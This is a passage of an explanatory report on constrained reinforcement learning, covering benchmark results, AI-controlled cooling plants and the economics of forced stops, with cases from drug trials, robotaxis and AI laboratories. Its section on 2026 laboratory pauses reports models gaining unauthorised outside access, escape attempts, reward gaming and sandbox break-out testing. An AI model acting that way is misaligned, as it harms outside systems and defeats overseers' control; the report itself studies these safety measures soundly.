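| Circle inside a boundary | 127.0 (45.0) | 89.9 (25.3) | CRPO, 114.5 (24.7) |
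| Reach a target with an arm | 205.9 (84.8) | 100.2 (23.9) | Sauté, 176.6 (6.2) |
| Walk below a speed limit | 5,376 (1,153) | 2,443 (12.0) | Lagrangian, 2,443 (12.0) |

In five of the six tasks, the best method that stayed within the limit kept at least 86 per cent of PPO's reward and reduced the cost by between 45 and 93 per cent. The exception was the speed-limit task, where the constraint restricted the forward movement that earned the robot its reward.

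But an operator has to choose a method in advance, and the best one varied by task. The Lagrangian method kept between 41 and 94 per cent of PPO's reward. Across the eight tasks and three difficulty levels, it met the limit in 96 per cent of cases, compared with 83 per cent for FOCOPS and 71 per cent for P3O. However, it had the highest reward among methods that met the limit in only two cases, compared with eight for P3O and six for FOCOPS.

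The 2019 result therefore holds in part. A simple Lagrangian method is still the most reliable way to meet the limit, but other methods often earn more reward. Tomilin and colleagues did not test CPO. FOCOPS, the most similar method in their study, did very well on the navigation and arm tasks but learned almost nothing in the walking tasks.

#### How much of the cost comes from the settings

Some of the lost reward came from poor settings rather than the constraint. PPO and the methods built on it stop encouraging a change once the likelihood ratio between the new and old policies is more than a set distance from 1. When Tomilin and colleagues reduced this distance from 0.3 to 0.1, the Lagrangian method's reward for pushing the block rose from 25 to 81, with the cost still just under 25. That is more than PPO earned with the original setting, although PPO might also have improved with the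 smaller distance. The original scores alone would have suggested that the constraint reduced the reward by more than half.

Older comparisons may also have used too few runs. With three seeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a final score extended about 40 per cent either side of the average, compared with 22 per cent with five seeds.

#### Tighter budgets

Tomilin and colleagues also ran the Lagrangian method with budgets of 15 and 35. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 lost much more reward than raising it to 35 gained. In theory, the best permitted policies should show this pattern. If an agent follows the best policy for a budget of 15 in half its episodes and the best policy for 35 in the rest, it stays within a budget of 25 on average and earns the average of the two rewards. The best policy for a budget of 25 must earn at least as much. Each further reduction of the same size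 therefore loses at least as much reward as the one before, so removing the last few violations loses the most.

In the hardest version of the six-legged task, the robot had to keep four feet off the ground. No method that met the limit earned a reward above 0.1, while PPO, which broke it, earned 15.6. This may mean that a safe gait is impossible, or that none of the methods found one. An operator with a real robot would also struggle to tell whether the constraint or the algorithm was at fault.

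#### Violations during training

For four of the methods, Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far the cost exceeded the limit on average over training. On five of the eight tasks, P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods they tested, but it exceeded the limit by the most on nearly every task where violations occurred. In the speed-limit task, its average excess was larger than the limit itself. The PID Lagrangian method, which responds to how fast violations are changing, exceeded the limit by less than the ordinary Lagrangian method on every task where either exceeded it.

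All four methods finished the speed-limit task within the budget, but three had exceeded it while learning. In the block and circle tasks, all four noticeably exceeded the budget, because the agent first had to discover which behaviour was unsafe. Fast learning and few violations were therefore partly in conflict.

Training without the constraint and adding it later did not work reliably. In a harder version of the arm task, all the tested methods except FOCOPS still exceeded the limit after starting from an unconstrained policy. But in a task where a two-legged robot had to step around hazards, this approach gave better results than training with the constraint from the start.

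### What a simulator cannot show

These experiments measure how much performance agents lose by staying within a moderate cost limit, not by avoiding violations altogether. In the goal task, most of the agents that met the limit had average costs just below 25 per episode. If an operator had removed the robot the first time it touched a hazard, most of these agents would probably not have finished an episode.

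The simulations also provide far more experience than most real systems could. A controller that acts every five minutes would take about 4,750 years to complete 500 million steps. A method that needs 100 times as much data may be practical in a simulation on a graphics processor but useless for training in a real building.

Even the learning time in one simulator doesn't reliably predict the learning time in another. Tomilin and colleagues trained one Lagrangian agent in CRAX and another in Safety-Gymnasium on nearly the same task, in which a four-legged robot had to walk below a speed limit. Both agents reached a reward of about 3,000 with a cost close to 25, but one took about 1.0 million steps and the other about 1.9 million. The simulators calculate ground contact differently, and the agents used different versions of the algorithm. A real robot would introduce further differences.

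In most experiments, the agents received numerical readings of their own movement. In the navigation tasks, they also located goals and hazards with simulated compasses and lidar, which measures distances with a laser. When Tomilin and colleagues replaced these inputs with camera images, the agents earned less reward and had more trouble meeting the limit. In five of the eight tasks, no method, including PPO, learned anything useful from images, so safety was not the only difficulty.

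### Cooling systems in service

#### Google's data centres

In 2016, DeepMind and Google developed a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) puts the savings at around 40 per cent of the energy used for cooling. Gamble and Gao announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) that the software would control the cooling directly.

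Every five minutes, the software took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effect of different settings and chose those that used the least energy within its safety constraints. According to ITWeb, the data centre's control system then checked these settings, and human operators continued to supervise. MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers cool* reports an improvement of 12 per cent at first and about 30 per cent after nine months. All these figures are Google's own, and they come from two different systems, so they don't show that direct control saved less energy than recommendations did.

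It is also uncertain whether this was reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count it as such, because no public primary source shows that the controller was more than a predictive model used to choose settings. Luo and colleagues, some of whom worked at DeepMind, call it reinforcement learning and describe their own algorithm as similar. Their agent also predicts the effects of settings and searches for the best one, so the disagreement may be mostly about what the term covers.

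#### The two commercial sites

The trials with Trane, in which Luo and colleagues' agent saved 9 and 13 per cent of the plants' energy, are better documented. The researchers compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand, and discarded the first two hours after each change of controller. They worked for the three companies involved, so the evaluation was not independent. However, engineers had improved the hand-written rules before the trials, so the agent might have saved more compared with the rules at an ordinary plant.

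The hand-written rules also took over automatically if the agent broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or had no permitted setting left. Staff could switch the agent off, and Trane then had to switch it back on by hand.

Nobody ran the agent without its constraints, so the trials do not measure how much the constraints increased energy use, but several details suggest that they did increase it. Some constraints conflicted and left the agent with no setting to choose. In other cases, the old rules used settings that the agent would have chosen if its constraints had allowed them. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to relax these constraints. They also left the number of running chillers to a hand-written rule, because a chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours and the agent's model covered only the next 15 minutes.

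The agent saved less when the weather was hot or the building needed a lot of cooling. The researchers suggest that the equipment was then close to its maximum capacity, which left the agent fewer useful choices.

One saving came from a badly calibrated sensor. The water supply had to stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C), but the sensor inside one chiller read 2°F too high. Setting that chiller to 45°F made the water colder than necessary, so the agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F. This saved energy without breaking the limit, but it removed the 2°F margin. If an engineer had recalibrated the sensor, the same setting would have made the water too warm until the agent adjusted.

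#### Other deployments

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes a reinforcement learning system that the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS developed with the Vector Institute, an AI research centre, to control temperatures at TELUS network sites. Cooling equipment accounts for about 40 per cent of the energy used at these sites. That figure is the share of energy use the system could reduce, not a measured saving.

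Luo and colleagues list a few smaller trials in real buildings, which covered a single office room, one floor of an office building, and the hot water and heat pumps of 20 houses. They note that most research on heating and cooling control has used only simulations. The race car doubled its prior policy's reward within a cost limit. This is further evidence that agents can improve under constraints on real hardware, but the car's trials were also short.

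### When a constraint improves performance

A constraint cannot raise the highest reward that any policy can earn, because it only removes policies from consideration. It can still help an agent that has limited time to learn, as in the sequence-design experiment, where moderate control gave slightly better results than none. Some researchers argue that constraints can improve performance because the agent wastes fewer trials.

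In the middle level of the CRAX goal task, three constrained methods earned more than twice PPO's reward, but avoiding hazards is unlikely to explain the difference. PPO earned 30.0 with a cost of 97.3. P3O earned 64.1 and FOCOPS 73.3, both with costs below 25. Sauté RL earned 61.3 while causing more violations than PPO, with a cost of 126.9. The ordinary Lagrangian method met the cost limit but earned only 16.7. PPO may have had poor settings for this task, and a fair test would tune it as carefully as the constrained methods.

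The cooling plants are a clearer example of how a constraint can help. Even with only four values for each continuous setting, there were about 10 million combinations, and the agent had to choose one within a minute. The constraints on its actions reduced the number to about 100,000, which made the search practical. They were based on engineers' knowledge of which combinations were not worth considering.

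Constraints are most likely to help when a violation earns no reward and the agent learns little from it, as when it tries to make a protein that a laboratory cannot produce. They are more likely to reduce reward when unsafe actions earn more reward than safe ones, as in the speed-limit task.

If a violation can end the deployment, a constraint also protects future reward. Benchmarks that start a new episode after each violation do not measure this benefit. Suppose a constraint reduces reward by 10 per cent but removes a 20 per cent chance that a year's deployment stops permanently at a random time. Such a stop loses half the year's reward on average, so an agent without the constraint also loses 10 per cent on average. If the chance of a stop is above 20 per cent, the constrained agent earns more on average.

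## How final a forced stop is

Most of the theory, including the survival bandit, treats a stop as permanent. In practice, operators and regulators often let a system return, sometimes within days. How cautious the system should be depends heavily on whether they will let it return.

### The same test with a permanent and a temporary stop

Suppose an old policy earns 1 unit a day for 1,000 days without violations. A new policy would earn 1.1 a day, but testing it carries a 20 per cent chance of a violation at the outset. If a violation ends the deployment for good, the expected total from testing is

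0.8 × 1,100 + 0.2 × 0 = 880,

so the operator should keep the old policy, which earns 1,000. If a violation only stops the system for 30 days, after which the old policy returns, the expected total is

0.8 × 1,100 + 0.2 × 970 = 1,074,

and the test is worthwhile. The highest acceptable chance of a violation is about 9 per cent with the permanent stop and 77 per cent with the 30-day stop.

At a 20 per cent risk, the operator should run the test if the stop would last less than 400 days. But operators seldom know in advance how long a stop would last. If a violation leads to a 30-day stop with probability r and a permanent one otherwise, the expected total is 880 + 194r, which exceeds 1,000 only if r is more than about 62 per cent.

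The test becomes more worthwhile with more days left if stops are temporary, and less worthwhile if they are permanent. With n days left, the test changes the expected total by 0.08n − 6 if a stop lasts 30 days, which is a gain when more than 75 days remain. If a stop is permanent, the change is −0.12n, which is always a loss.

The best choice can also depend on earlier stops. If the first violation brings a 30-day stop and the second a permanent one, the operator should test a new policy once but not try another after a violation, because a second test with the same odds would lower the expected total for the remaining 970 days from 970 to about 854. An agent can learn to act differently after the first stop if its state includes the number of earlier stops, much as Sauté RL includes the remaining budget.

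#### Harm to other people

These totals include only the operator's reward, not harm to others. If a violation also does harm worth h units, the expected total with a 30-day stop falls to 1,074 − 0.2h, and the test is no longer worthwhile once h exceeds 370. A shorter stop does not reduce this harm.

An operator who ignores harm will therefore test too readily when stops are short. If h is 500, the test does more harm than good, but an operator who counts only their own reward will run it unless the stop would last more than 400 days. A regulator could impose stops that long, but the public would lose a useful service for over a year. Making the operator pay for the harm would also deter the test, and the stop would then need to last only as long as the repair. Both approaches require someone to put a price on a violation, which the managers of the cooling plants found very hard even for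 a breached temperature limit.

### Who orders a stop and what ends it

The table compares US drug trials, three robotaxi companies and two AI developers.

| Stop | Trigger | Who ordered it | Length | Terms of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical hold on a drug trial | Unreasonable risk to participants, among other grounds | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No fixed limit | The FDA accepts the answers to its objections |
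| Cruise, 2023 | Injury to a pedestrian and a dispute over safety information | California's Department of Motor Vehicles | No fixed limit; driverless service never returned | The department is satisfied that the cars are safe |
| Zoox, 2025 | Collision | The company | Less than a month | Software update |
| Waymo in San Francisco, 2025 | City power cut | The company | About a day | Power cut eases |
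| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Unauthorised actions by models | The company | Two weeks, longer for some work | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Unauthorised actions by models | The company | Several weeks, longer for some work | New monitoring, or a manual review |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Unauthorised internet access by a model | The company | 11 days | Repair of flaws found in security tests |

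#### Drug trials

Medical researchers usually write their stopping rules before a trial begins. Early trials of cancer drugs often use a "3+3" design, in which three patients receive a dose. If none has a severe side effect, the next group receives a higher dose. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the trial moves to a higher dose only if none of those three has one. If two or more patients at one dose have severe side effects, the researchers stop raising the dose and usually go back to a lower one.

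A dose that causes severe side effects in 10 per cent of patients passes this test 91 per cent of the time. It would pass only 73 per cent of the time if one severe side effect among the first three patients were enough to fail it. The second chance also lets through more bad doses, but the increase is smaller. A dose that causes severe side effects in half of patients passes 17 per cent of the time instead of 12.5 per cent. The trial can also continue after a dose fails, because lower doses remain available.

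In larger trials, a committee of outside experts often reviews the results at planned intervals and can recommend stopping because of harm, clear benefit or little prospect of a useful result. The FDA can also impose a clinical hold, which means the sponsor cannot enrol new patients and existing patients normally stop taking the drug. Once the sponsor has answered every objection, the FDA has 30 days to reply. If all the studies in an application stay on hold for a year or more, the FDA can declare the application inactive.

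A sponsor therefore knows who will decide on a return and how long each decision can take, but not how long it will need to produce satisfactory answers or whether it can.

#### Robotaxis

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and dragged her while trying to pull over. Later that month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver. The department judged the cars unsafe for public use and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then stopped its driverless service across the country.

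The suspension had no fixed length, and Cruise could still test cars in California with a safety driver. During 2024 it put some cars back on the road in other states with people at the wheel. But General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi programme in December 2024, before any driverless service had resumed, citing growing competition and the time and money the programme would need.

The stop was legally temporary, but it became permanent because the owner was no longer willing to pay for a return. An operator who estimates r from the regulator's rules alone could therefore overestimate it by a lot. The accusation about safety information also suggests that a company's conduct after a violation can affect its chance of returning, since a regulator has to rely partly on what the company reports.

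Other robotaxi stops were much shorter. Zoox paused its driverless cars after a collision in Las Vegas in April 2025 and resumed after updating their software. Waymo suspended its San Francisco service for about a day in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights and some of its cars blocked junctions. Waymo's stop was a response to conditions in the city, so it is weak evidence of how long a service stays off the road after breaking a safety constraint.

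### Pauses at AI laboratories

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems or the internet during training or testing. Both companies paused some of their reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company paused certain frontier training, including some for its model Astra, for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, monitoring and alignment training. Smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls. A large reinforcement learning run restarted on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place, but some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. OpenAI prioritised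 safety and alignment work when it moved workloads to more secure environments.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar staged return. The company paused higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which its models practise, for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect escape attempts. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed a manual review and others needed an updated classifier. Anthropic also paused cyber evaluations and resumed them with tighter rules, including a check before every evaluation that the test environment is sealed.

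Anthropic had also interrupted training work before these incidents. In February it discarded three days of one model's training after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards, and resumed from an earlier saved version. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems and reinstated those only after repairs. Restoring an earlier version of a model is an easy way to undo what it learned, but it cannot undo physical damage to a building or injury to a road user.

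The freeze also shows that strict conditions for return can be weaker in practice. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on 20 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that the pause also covered internal use of the company's frontier models.

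Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that OpenAI will not resume training the model involved in the September incident. The stop was therefore permanent for that model, although it was temporary for the company. Similarly, in the worked example, the old policy comes back after the 30-day stop but the new one does not.

Other models returned under tighter limits. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. An agent that returns under such limits has fewer actions to try, so it may learn more slowly even though the stop was short.

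#### Who decides that the terms are met

The FDA decides when a drug trial can leave a clinical hold, but OpenAI and Anthropic each decided when their own training could resume. Outside checks were limited. The Straits Times reports that two safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

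The same difficulty arose over a later delay at Anthropic, which no violation had triggered. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check when the work is good enough. It still accepts that something was probably delayed, because Anthropic also mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

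### A training pause usually costs less

A stop in deployment takes away a service that people are using. A pause in training usually leaves the existing version in service and delays its replacement. Suppose the new policy in the worked example has its violation in training, and the operator discards it while the old policy keeps running. The expected total is then

0.8 × 1,100 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 1,080.

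If the operator can repair the new policy and introduce it 30 days late, the expected total is about 1,099, almost the full 1,100. So even an operator who would face a permanent stop in deployment has good reason to find violations in training, provided that training cannot harm anyone outside it. The 2026 incidents did not meet that condition, because the models reached other people's systems.

Pausing training can still set a company back against its competitors. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its pause hurt its competitive position. According to Lotz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Neither statement quantifies the loss, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic kept releasing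 new models throughout the autumn.

Competition could also make a stop in deployment more harmful, because customers may leave permanently. In the worked example with a 30-day stop, the test is worthwhile only if the old policy earns at least 62 per cent of its former reward after it returns.

Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait between training each model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait slows progress, but because it applies whether or not anything goes wrong, it gives researchers no extra reason to avoid an experiment that might cause a violation.

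Some stops happen between training and public deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model that a limited group of employees had been using, after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI then used those failures to build new tests. Some employees lost a tool, but the stop produced information that could make later models safer, a benefit that the worked example leaves out.

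### How much a few cases can show

Five of the stops in the table followed a violation by a particular company's system, and four of them ended in at least a partial return. If these were independent cases drawn at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance of a return would run from about 28 to 99 per cent. The operator in the worked example needs to know whether that chance is above 62 per cent, and five cases are too few to determine this.

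The true uncertainty is larger, because the cases are neither independent nor a random sample. Two come from OpenAI, the second soon after the first. Companies also have more reason to announce that they have resumed a major programme than that they have abandoned a small one. Only two of the five stops, Zoox's and Cruise's, were in public deployment, and only Zoox returned.

The three laboratory pauses are weak evidence about what a regulator would do, because the companies set their own terms and wanted to resume. Clinical holds are far more common and could support a better estimate, but a drug's effects don't change during a hold, whereas a retrained agent may have a new policy that needs testing again.
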